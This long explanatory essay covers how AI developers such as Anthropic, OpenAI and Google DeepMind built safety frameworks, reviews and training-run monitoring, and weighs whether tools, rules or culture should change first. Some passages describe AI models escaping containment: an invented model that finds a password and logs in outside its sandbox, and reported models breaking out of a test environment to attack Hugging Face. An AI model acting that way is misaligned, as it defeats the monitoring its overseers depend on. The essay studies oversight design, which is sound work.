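# How AI research organisations introduce safety review, and whether tools, rules or culture should change first

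## What a safety process is, and what has to change when one is introduced

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies or laboratories that train their own advanced AI models. These organisations developed around research and arranged their work so that people could try promising ideas quickly. As the models became more capable, developers added tests for dangerous abilities, meetings that can delay a release, and software that monitors what a model does. Each is a safety process, meaning a repeated activity that aims to find or reduce danger from a model. Many developers have also published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which abilities in a model require which safeguards, and who decides.

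Introducing a safety process into a working research organisation changes people's work as well as the software. Someone takes on a new duty, someone else can no longer start an experiment without asking, and people who built their careers on speed have to put up with delay. Researchers and managers disagree about which of these changes should come first. The order matters because, if it is wrong, the process may end up as one more form to fill in.

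### From training run to release

A model is created in a training run, in which many chips spend weeks or months adjusting the numbers inside it. The model first learns to predict text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Many of these tasks involve software tools, so a half-trained model may be running programs, editing files or sending requests over a network. It can therefore be dangerous before anyone has put it to use.

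The next stage is internal use, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often work with fewer restrictions than customers will have, and some use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. This stage can last months. It took about six for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. When it did, Anthropic gave the model only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. The last stage is release to customers or the public, which some models never reach.

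Safety processes enter at several points along this path. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and developers evaluate unfinished versions during training as well as the finished model. In a safety review, named people examine the evidence and decide whether to delay or stop a training run, internal use or a release. Delaney and colleagues explain that under laws in California and New York, developers are expected to review their safeguards before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

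Monitoring goes on while the model is running, whether it is being trained or used by staff or customers. Incident response starts when something has gone wrong. People contain the damage, look for the cause and tell those who need to know. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In an internal audit, staff who did not do the work check that the other processes followed the rules. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists audits and post-incident reviews among the ways to scrutinise internal use. Many developers leave internal audit out of their written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers, and seven got zero for internal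 audit.

A single checkpoint would not be enough, as the history of Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before using it more widely inside the company as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on a live network are hard to reproduce in a short review. Anthropic's full assessment of the model drew on staff reports from pilot use and on automated monitoring as well as on tests.

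### Tools, formal structure and culture

Any of these processes has tools, such as tests, monitors, isolated computing environments and alerts. It also has a formal structure of written rules, roles, reporting lines and authority to decide. And it depends on culture, which is what people in the organisation believe about danger and do about it when no rule compels them. Technical change alters the tools, while social change alters the formal structure or the culture. Because "social change" can mean either, people who argue about what should change first often misunderstand each other. A manager who wants "social change first" may mean appointing a head of safety with power to stop a release, which a chief executive can do in an afternoon. A colleague may use the same words to mean that researchers must come to care about the danger, which takes longer.

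The term "safety culture" has long been ambiguous. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl accident, and defined it in *Safety Culture* (1991) as "attitudinal as well as structural". Their definition covers both the framework for which management is responsible and the attitude of staff who work within it, so a reporting line is part of the culture. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use "culture" more narrowly, for the norms, meanings and practices through which people work out the right way to act. They warn engineers against treating it as an operating system that somebody can install. The narrow sense is more useful for deciding whether tools, rules or culture should change first, since a company can redraw its reporting lines without changing how anyone thinks.

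Tools, rules and culture overlap. A setting that automatically pauses a training run after half an hour is software, but it also determines who bears the consequences of a false alarm. To tell the three apart, it usually helps to ask who would have to make the change: an engineer, a manager with the power to issue rules, or nearly everybody.

### One rule, taken apart

Suppose a developer adopts a rule that no training run in which the model uses software tools may start without monitoring. The developer and everything that happens to it below are invented, but the rule is realistic. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar one. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass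 suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

On the technical side, the invented developer needs a record of every command the model issues and a detector that flags the dangerous ones. It needs a way to test the detector, such as planting bad behaviour and counting how much the detector catches. The program that launches training runs should not start a tool-using run with no monitor attached, and alerts have to reach someone's phone. The developer also needs a way to pause a run without losing two weeks of work, because people will hesitate to stop a run if doing so destroys it.

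The formal part of the process has to define what counts as a tool, including whether a calculator does, and specify who may grant an exception and for how long. The developer needs a rota of engineers for nights and weekends and a budget for the computing cost. It also needs to name a person who may pause a run and a person who may approve the restart, and to state whether the first needs anyone's agreement to pause it. Someone outside the research team should check every few months that exceptions have not become the normal case.

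A safety process also depends on culture. A researcher has to describe her run honestly even when the label "uses tools" means two days' delay, and an engineer has to look carefully at the fifth alarm of the week after four false ones. A team has to forgive the junior colleague who paused its run unnecessarily, and people have to mention odd behaviour that no detector flagged. The IAEA's advisers wrote of nuclear plants that sound procedures are not enough "if merely practised mechanically".

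Suppose the monitor works perfectly. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, it flags that a model in training has found a password and used it to log in to a machine outside its isolated environment.

Without the rota, the alert goes to a message channel that nobody opens until nine on Monday. The tools have done all they can, but the model still has 31 hours before anyone sees the alert.

Suppose the engineer is back on call but has no authority. She reads the alert within five minutes and understands it, but she cannot pause the run without the consent of the research lead, who wants more evidence because the run should finish on Wednesday. According to Kroll and colleagues, the difference lies in whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive or argues the matter afresh each time. OpenAI's actual rule settles this in advance. The most serious alerts go to the safety,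 security and research teams together, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. These promises, which all concern formal structure, appear in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and one team's early sightings of trouble had not led to a response.

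In the last case, the handbook grants the authority, but people are unwilling to use it. Any engineer on call may pause any run, and nobody ever has. The engineer who proposed a pause last year spent a week explaining himself to the head of research, and everyone on the rota knows the story. So the engineer on call opens a ticket and hopes that the login was a fluke. This unwillingness matters because, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) explains, senior managers make the major decisions on risk, but people several levels below them create it and see it. Courage alone is not enough, however. Kroll and colleagues argue that even if a culture permits a junior to overrule a senior, the override holds only if the organisation has already decided to take a short-term loss to avoid a larger one.

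In each of these versions the training run continues, even though the developer can truthfully say that it monitors its runs. Willing and well-organised staff without a detector would do no better, because they would have nothing to look at. A working process eventually needs all the parts, but the example does not show which to build first.

### Who starts the change

Adoption is top-down when leaders order a change, and bottom-up when staff start it and it spreads among colleagues. For example, the chief executive might announce the monitoring rule the week after an accident. Or two engineers might write a monitor for their own runs, which other teams copy and the company makes compulsory a year later, when most people already use it.

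The IAEA's advisers leaned towards starting at the top, because they thought high-level policies create the working environment and condition how individuals behave. Kroll and colleagues describe a more mixed case from software companies. Site reliability engineers, who keep large internet services running, campaigned for an advance commitment to delay new features whenever a service became too unreliable, which had to come from leaders. Who starts also does not determine what changes first. A chief executive can begin by buying software or by changing how she reacts to bad news, and a group of engineers has much the same choice.

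### Rules that stay on paper

The authority that existed only in the handbook is an example of what sociologists call decoupling, in which an organisation keeps a formal rule on paper while daily work goes on as before. The classic account is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Field studies had repeatedly found broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to control anything, although earlier theorists had mostly assumed that organisations have departments, job titles and procedures because these coordinate the work.

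Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations also adopt structures because society regards them as marks of a proper organisation. These expectations come from laws, courts, professions and public opinion. An organisation that meets them gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive, whether or not the structure works. In one example about safety, they say companies need No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement", because a company without them risks a charge of negligence or even the closure of its building.

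Adopted rules are general, so they often don't fit the case at hand, and rules from different sources contradict each other. An organisation could refuse a rule, but it would lose legitimacy. It could openly admit that the rule does not fit, or promise reform later, but either would discredit its current structure. Decoupling avoids these problems. Managers leave the rule in place, delegate the work to professionals they trust, keep the goals vague and inspect little, since close inspection would only document the mismatch. The organisation keeps its outside support and has fewer internal quarrels, and staff remain free to deal with practical problems as they arise.

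This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in decoupled organisations mostly act in good faith and often work hard behind the scenes to make things work, and they declined to say whether such organisations do worse overall. That view may be fair for a school, but it is less reassuring for a monitor that exists to catch a rare and serious event, because ordinary work gives no sign that the monitor no longer has any effect. At the invented developer, decoupling might consist of a box marked "monitoring on" in the launch form, exceptions that go through by default in busy weeks, and a quarterly check that counts the ticked boxes.

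The theory is nearly fifty years old, draws many of its examples from schools and hospitals, and offers propositions to test rather than measurements. But its conditions fit AI developers fairly well. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders find it hard to appraise what an organisation produces, and they named research and development units among their examples. A safety process is meant to prevent accidents, and an accident that did not happen is very hard to appraise. Outside expectations are also growing, now that California and New York require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues caution that their scores for written frameworks cannot show what companies do in practice. For the same reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advises outside auditors to check not just whether safety policies exist, but whether people in the organisation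 look for hidden faults before they cause an incident.

### The question of order

Writers on the subject give four answers to what a research organisation that works fast and has no monitoring rule should change first. Each answer would have the invented developer do something different next week.

- Start with tools and formal structure. Make the launch program refuse unmonitored runs, and put in writing who may stop one. People will get used to the procedure, and their attitudes will follow from what they do every day.
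- Start with culture. Until researchers believe in the danger and trust their managers to welcome bad news, they will tick the box and carry on, so the beliefs and the trust have to come before the rule.
- Change tools and working relations together. Have the researchers who train the models design the monitor with the engineers who will answer its alarms, because a detector that suits one division of labour will fail under another.
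- Add safeguards as experience shows the need. Put a simple monitor on the riskiest runs, see what it misses and who ignores it, and let those failures decide whether the next repair is to the software, the rota or the way people treat each other.

Much of the dispute depends on whether people who follow a procedure only because it is required eventually come to believe in it or get better at working round it, and researchers can observe which happens.

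## How AI developers have brought in safety review since 2023

AI developers had to decide whether to change tools, rules or culture first when nobody yet knew which order was best. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework between September 2023 and May 2024, and have since built most of their formal review around these documents. All three have revised their frameworks, usually giving reasons, so outsiders can follow what each company promised, when, and what it later withdrew.

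### The first frameworks

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Language models were then little more than chat programs, as Anthropic (2026) recalled when it rewrote the policy, and the company wanted rules for dangers that did not exist yet but could appear quickly. It made a series of if-then promises. For example, if a model was capable enough in biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It called each set of safeguards an "AI Safety Level". Levels 2 and 3 were fairly detailed, but Anthropic left level 4 and above mostly blank because it could not tell what safeguards models at those levels would need.

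In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic also committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The company undertook to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for the policy internally.

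Anthropic hoped that making safeguards a condition of launching a model would show its large and growing workforce that they mattered, and so speed up work on them. People who would start with tools and formal structure similarly expect priorities to follow once a requirement is written.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which set out who would do the safety work as well as the rules. OpenAI assigned a Preparedness team to research, test for and forecast dangers, and to run safety drills. The team would report to a new Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, that would prepare leaders and directors for safety decisions.

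Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024 and has revised it three times, most recently in April 2026. The framework uses "critical capability levels", which are AI abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards.

The three documents are similar partly because the companies copied one another. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Anthropic counts the spread of similar frameworks among its policy's successes. A less flattering possibility, based on Meyer and Rowan's theory, is that developers came to need a framework to seem respectable. The copying is consistent with both explanations, since a company would copy a framework that works in much the same way as one that merely looks proper.

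### From a test to a decision

Anthropic's procedure is the most fully documented of the three. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, centres on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model, as well as any internal model that poses significantly more danger than those in earlier reports because it might carry out sabotage or could automate AI research.

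At Anthropic, staff with expertise in each danger assess the risks and draft a report. They must describe what the models can do, how they tend to behave, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains, and argue whether the benefits justify that risk. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. Anthropic's policy doesn't assign anyone to make a formal recommendation to them.

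Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both receive the internal criticism along with the report. But if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' models already create similar danger, the chief executive and the officer need explicit approval from both bodies in advance.

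Employees below the two decision-makers can object in several ways. At least 200 employees see the full report, and the rest of the staff with ordinary clearance see a lightly edited version. Until July 2026 the full text was meant for all of them, but Anthropic restricted access because some of the material was very sensitive and the company was growing. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work under that officer, and a complaint about the officer also reaches a member of the board. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report from retaliation. These channels are for breaches, not for disagreement with a properly made decision. Employees can add to the criticism before a decision is made, but the policy gives nobody below the two decision-makers the power to delay a release.

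Anthropic must get outside review only when a model can automate AI research and the public report omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions, or when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive after the decision. Anthropic is working towards getting them before the board and the Trust review the report.

OpenAI's procedure adds a step in which a separate group makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can either decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for a "deep dive" with human experts or laboratory studies. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report listing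 each way harm could occur, the safeguard against it, and the evidence that the safeguard works. The group then recommends deployment, more testing, or different conditions. Its members are supposed to keep their requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

A separate recommendation doesn't bind anyone, but it creates a record. OpenAI commits to recording the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, so people inside the company can find out if leaders overrule the group. The written criticism that accompanies Anthropic's Risk Report partly serves the same purpose.

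Google discloses much less. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the "appropriate governance function", which the company does not identify, decides whether the remaining danger is acceptable. The section on governance is one paragraph long. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes the new version overall but criticises Google for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. In a separate account of its work on responsible AI, Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, but does not link it to the framework's unnamed function.

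| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses and drafts | Internal subject experts | Staff who run the tests and compile two reports | Internal experts, with outsiders as needed |
| Who recommends | No separate body; internal critics comment | Safety Advisory Group | Not stated |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | "Appropriate governance function"; a Launch Review forum approves releases |
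| Part played by the board | Learns of decisions; must approve some, together with the Trust | A committee oversees decisions | Not stated for individual models |
| How staff can object | Comments on drafts; anonymous reports of breaches | Any employee can report a possible breach | "Escalation procedures", without detail |
| Does review cover internal use before release? | The officer approves relevant decisions; published analysis may follow within 30 days | For major new agents, for large-scale use of models with high cyber ability, and during development at the top danger level | For "high-risk" internal use, when the danger is loss of control or faster AI research; not for misuse |

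All three companies attach conditions to the review of internal use, and each judges for itself whether a model or a use meets them. Anthropic's 30 days, for instance, begin when the company determines that an internal model poses significantly more risk than earlier ones, by which time staff may already be using it. Anthropic must then assess in its next Risk Report whether the decision was reasonable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, has since set out safeguards for every stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

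### What the companies changed, and why

The first large revision of Anthropic's safety policy came from experience using it. In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance. It lists the shortfalls on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step. In one field, the tests did not establish the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much danger, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance.

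So Anthropic moved comprehensive testing from every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It also stopped specifying tests in advance for the board to approve, since its best tests changed too fast. Anthropic publicly admitted that its rule didn't fit, an admission Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to avoid. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic loosened the rule whenever it became inconvenient, and the documents support that reading about equally well.

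The policy had its first big effect on tools in May 2025, when Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards to a model. To meet that standard, it had developed classifiers, programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic credits the policy with this work, but this is the company's account of its own success, and other developers built similar classifiers. Anthropic believes its example encouraged them. That same month, version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users.

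OpenAI had different reasons for its second version, in April 2025. Newer training methods let the company release better models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with slower studies to check them from time to time. It also expected to need real safeguards for its models soon, and these take more planning across the company than measuring abilities does. OpenAI deleted the danger levels "low" and "medium" because, in over a year, they had played no part in how the work was done.

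Another clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the release, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall danger, and announce the change. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival.

#### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and gave up the commitment to stop regardless of what other companies did. Its main argument was that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

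Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. The upper levels it had left blank had turned out to be hard to define. RAND, a research institute, considers the strongest security standard in its own study impossible at present and probably beyond any company without help from national security agencies. Governments had shown less interest in safety than Anthropic had hoped. The company could have made the upper levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

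The difficulty of measuring danger is the reason most relevant to what should change first. An if-then promise needs a test that shows when its condition has been met. Anthropic found that its models came close to a threshold without anyone being able to establish whether they had crossed it. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the danger was low, but passing did not prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution in these cases, but its tests could not yet show when its rules required them. A company in that position will struggle to persuade others to stop at the same threshold.

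In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, against which it publicly grades itself. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model is containing the danger and that its own measures fall short of theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either case applies. In April, after readers asked for clearer wording, it added that it remains free to pause for any other reason.

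#### OpenAI reaches the top of its scale

OpenAI's framework has a level called Critical. If a model reaches that level for cyberattacks, the company must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have critical cyber abilities. Eleven days later, it announced that it would "evolve" its safety framework because it needed to go beyond its current approach. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold, though smaller training runs continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that most of the old document dated from 2023, and that OpenAI presented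 the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards, not only a reaction to its models' attack on the software platform Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the model's Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given, under the existing framework, which the company was about to replace.

OpenAI had meanwhile reorganised the people who worked on the framework. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The technology news site TNW covered the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which included OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson told TNW that the team still existed and that research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Neither side disputes that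 senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects. The former head of Preparedness, who had joined in February, has moved to work on AI that improves itself.

According to the newspaper, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public. TNW also offers a better argument, that a central safety team can end up just filing warnings, while specialists inside the teams that build the models can act on what they find. The drawbacks are that no single team may be looking at all the dangers together, and that the people who judge a product work beside those who want to ship it. Whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks depends on how managers treat the specialists, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

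### What outsiders now ask of a developer's organisation

Until 2025 a developer could change its framework as it liked, and no law referred to the document. Two sets of rules have changed that. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. The standard is demanding on paper. The Code's definition of "state-of-the-art" requires signatories to go "beyond best practice" (quoted in a sample framework for developers by METR, 2025, an organisation that tests AI models).

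The Code also addresses culture directly in Measure 8.3, which commits signatories to promote a healthy risk culture among the people who manage serious risks. Its examples include leaders explaining the framework to staff, people being free to challenge decisions, and staff reporting in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. Such surveys are about as close as a rule can get to culture in the narrow sense, because they cover what people would do, not only whether a reporting channel exists.

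California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. What counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The fine gives companies some reason to keep their commitments, but it could also lead their lawyers to word those commitments vaguely.

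Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded to regulation by writing a second document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is meant to meet California and EU requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach. The Governance Framework covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Governance Framework. The document has sections on incident response, security and responsibility but none on culture, though it is only the public summary of what OpenAI gives the EU. GovAI's post on Google's framework argues that separate compliance documents were unnecessary and that Google was right to keep a single document.

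In the United States, the federal government has asked for more structure without making it law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page commitment. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after deployment.
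- An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether people are fixing the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The agreement has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories left open who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor should test, whether anyone will publish the results, and what a board must do when it hears of a serious problem. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord raises the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

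The second layer will be new for many developers, because few of their frameworks provide for internal audit. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe. None of the Accord's four layers concerns what staff believe or whether they speak up.

### How the frameworks score

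By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practices in older high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the passage that justified it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that a company or a critic could check the judgement.

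Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. To see how far the field's youth explained these scores, the researchers imagined a company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. It would score 54 per cent.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practice from all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
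| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who may challenge them, as well as audit, the board, transparency and risk culture. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but still have to invent much of the science of measuring AI risk. If so, formal structure is the easiest part to get right early, yet most companies had not written it down. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on that criterion, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 per cent each for mentioning something similar.

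The researchers also found that most companies avoid committing themselves on the most important decisions, such as whether to pause, by using phrases like "may consider". It's often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. No company scored as high as 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept.

These marks are partly out of date, because Anthropic and Google have both replaced the versions that the researchers scored. The researchers also assessed only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. The method is weaker still for culture, because the marks depend on whether a company's framework says it encourages people to speak up, regardless of how freely its staff do so.

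### The order that the record shows

On paper, developers introduced formal structure first, then tools, and have barely begun to address culture. Anthropic named an officer and set its thresholds in 2023, well before it had the classifiers that the third level called for. OpenAI created its advisory group almost three years before its rule on monitoring tool-using training runs, which followed the Hugging Face incident. Where the companies' frameworks address culture at all, they mostly provide reporting channels. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, already included a way for staff to report breaches anonymously, though that doesn't show whether staff feel safe using it.

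The order of these changes is less clear than it looks from the dates, because policies have publication dates but the beliefs behind them usually don't. The record would look the same whether a company's founders wrote a policy because they already worried about catastrophe or wrote it first and hoped the worry would follow. Developers have also kept revising their tools and rules in response to each other. Anthropic loosened its testing rules when the tests proved immature, and OpenAI had to start rewriting its framework when a model reached a level for which nobody had specified the safeguards.

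Daily practice is even harder to see from outside. Readers of Anthropic's first policy could not know that some tests lacked basic techniques until the company told them, and for more than a year outsiders could not tell that two of OpenAI's danger levels were unused. In August 2026, a newspaper and OpenAI disagreed about whether the Preparedness team still existed.

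## The case for putting tools and formal structure first

Supporters of this view hold that leaders should change what people do and let attitudes follow. Managers introduce a rule, along with tools that make it easy to follow and hard to ignore. People repeat the required action, see what it achieves, and in time come to believe in it. At the invented developer, researchers would grumble when the launch program blocked an unmonitored run, but they would attach a monitor. Some months later a monitor would catch a model doing something alarming, and after that even people who had opposed the rule would think an unmonitored run careless.

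### How to build a culture out of practices

Supporters can agree that culture matters a great deal. Reason (1997), a psychologist who studied accidents, noted in *Engineering a Safety Culture* that airlines worldwide flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews, yet in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident was 42 times higher on the worst airlines than on the best. He attributed most of the gap to safety culture, though he did not measure how much. He objected to the idea that a company acquires such a culture through something like a religious conversion. A bad accident can convert people, but the effect often wears off. Managers can rarely get adults to change their values, but they can alter the structures and systems that shared practices depend on.

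He therefore divided safety culture into parts that a company could build. People have to report their own errors, trust that the company will punish only reckless or malicious acts, let the experts at the scene make the decisions in an emergency, and act on what they learn.

Two aviation reporting schemes got more reports from pilots without first having to persuade them to be more candid. Pilots have good reasons to keep quiet about their mistakes, and NASA's reporting system for American aviation removes most of them. The regulator waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and meets a few other conditions. NASA's staff remove the names and destroy the original report, and they have no power to discipline anybody. The system began with about 400 reports a month and was receiving more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s. At British Airways, which had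 a similar policy, reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while the number in the two most dangerous categories fell by two-thirds in two years.

These are before-and-after figures with no comparison airline. Reason also cites a Swedish study of workplace accidents, in which a reporting scheme drew more suggestions from staff but did not significantly reduce accidents. After participants learned to recognise critical incidents, injuries became 56 per cent less severe but no less frequent.

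Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argues in *Organising for Safety* that campaigns to win hearts and minds seldom work, because the real source of culture is an organisation's structure. He writes on the first page that structure determines culture "to a large extent" (quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog, *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure*, 2019).

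His best example, from the talk *The use and abuse of culture* (2018), is a programme that the oil company BP ran a few months before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005. Workshops taught staff to notice early signs of danger. They became good at it and reported what they saw, but BP had provided no extra resources for dealing with the reports, and people soon lost faith in the approach.

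In *The Use and Abuse of “Culture”*, Hopkins (2018) explains that after its well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in 2010, BP had its safety managers report to more senior safety managers, in a line that ran up to the chief executive. Each regional business had a safety manager on its management committee, who could oppose the head of the business without endangering their career. Hopkins says the company came to care more about operating well, but his evidence is an interview with one of those managers, and he gives no measure of safety.

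In *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, Monteiro, Hopkins and Melo reached a similar conclusion from three episodes at one oil and gas company in which dispersed authority had contributed to bad outcomes. They recommend a safety structure that is more centralised and more independent of business pressure. By their reasoning, it matters a great deal whether OpenAI's reorganised Preparedness staff report to the head of safety, as the company says, or to people who want to release the model.

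Some of this argument is true by definition, because Hopkins defines culture as a group's collective practices. A company that changes its practices has therefore changed its culture, whatever its staff think. The claim that beliefs follow needs separate support, so he draws on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. They can relieve it by changing their beliefs. For example, few people wore seat belts until governments made them compulsory and fined those who refused. Wearing a belt became a habit, and most people now think it sensible.

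The seat belt example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it, because evidence that belts save lives may also have persuaded drivers. Seat belts are also an easy case, because buckling up takes two seconds and a police officer can see whether a driver has done it. Pausing a training run can delay work by days, and nobody can see whether an engineer read an alert carefully.

People may also learn the wrong lesson from experience, because major accidents are so rare that shortcuts usually work. Hopkins, in *Why ‘safety cultures’ don’t work*, gives the example of drilling crews who rely on one barrier in a well, where theory calls for two or three, because one has always been enough. He wants companies to count the small events that come before a disaster. Air traffic controllers record and study every case in which two aircraft come closer than the required distance, even when they are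 still far apart. Oil companies could count how often managers let someone override a safety system. An AI developer could count exceptions to its monitoring rule and the minutes before someone reads an alert. Staff would then see signs of danger every week, even without an accident.

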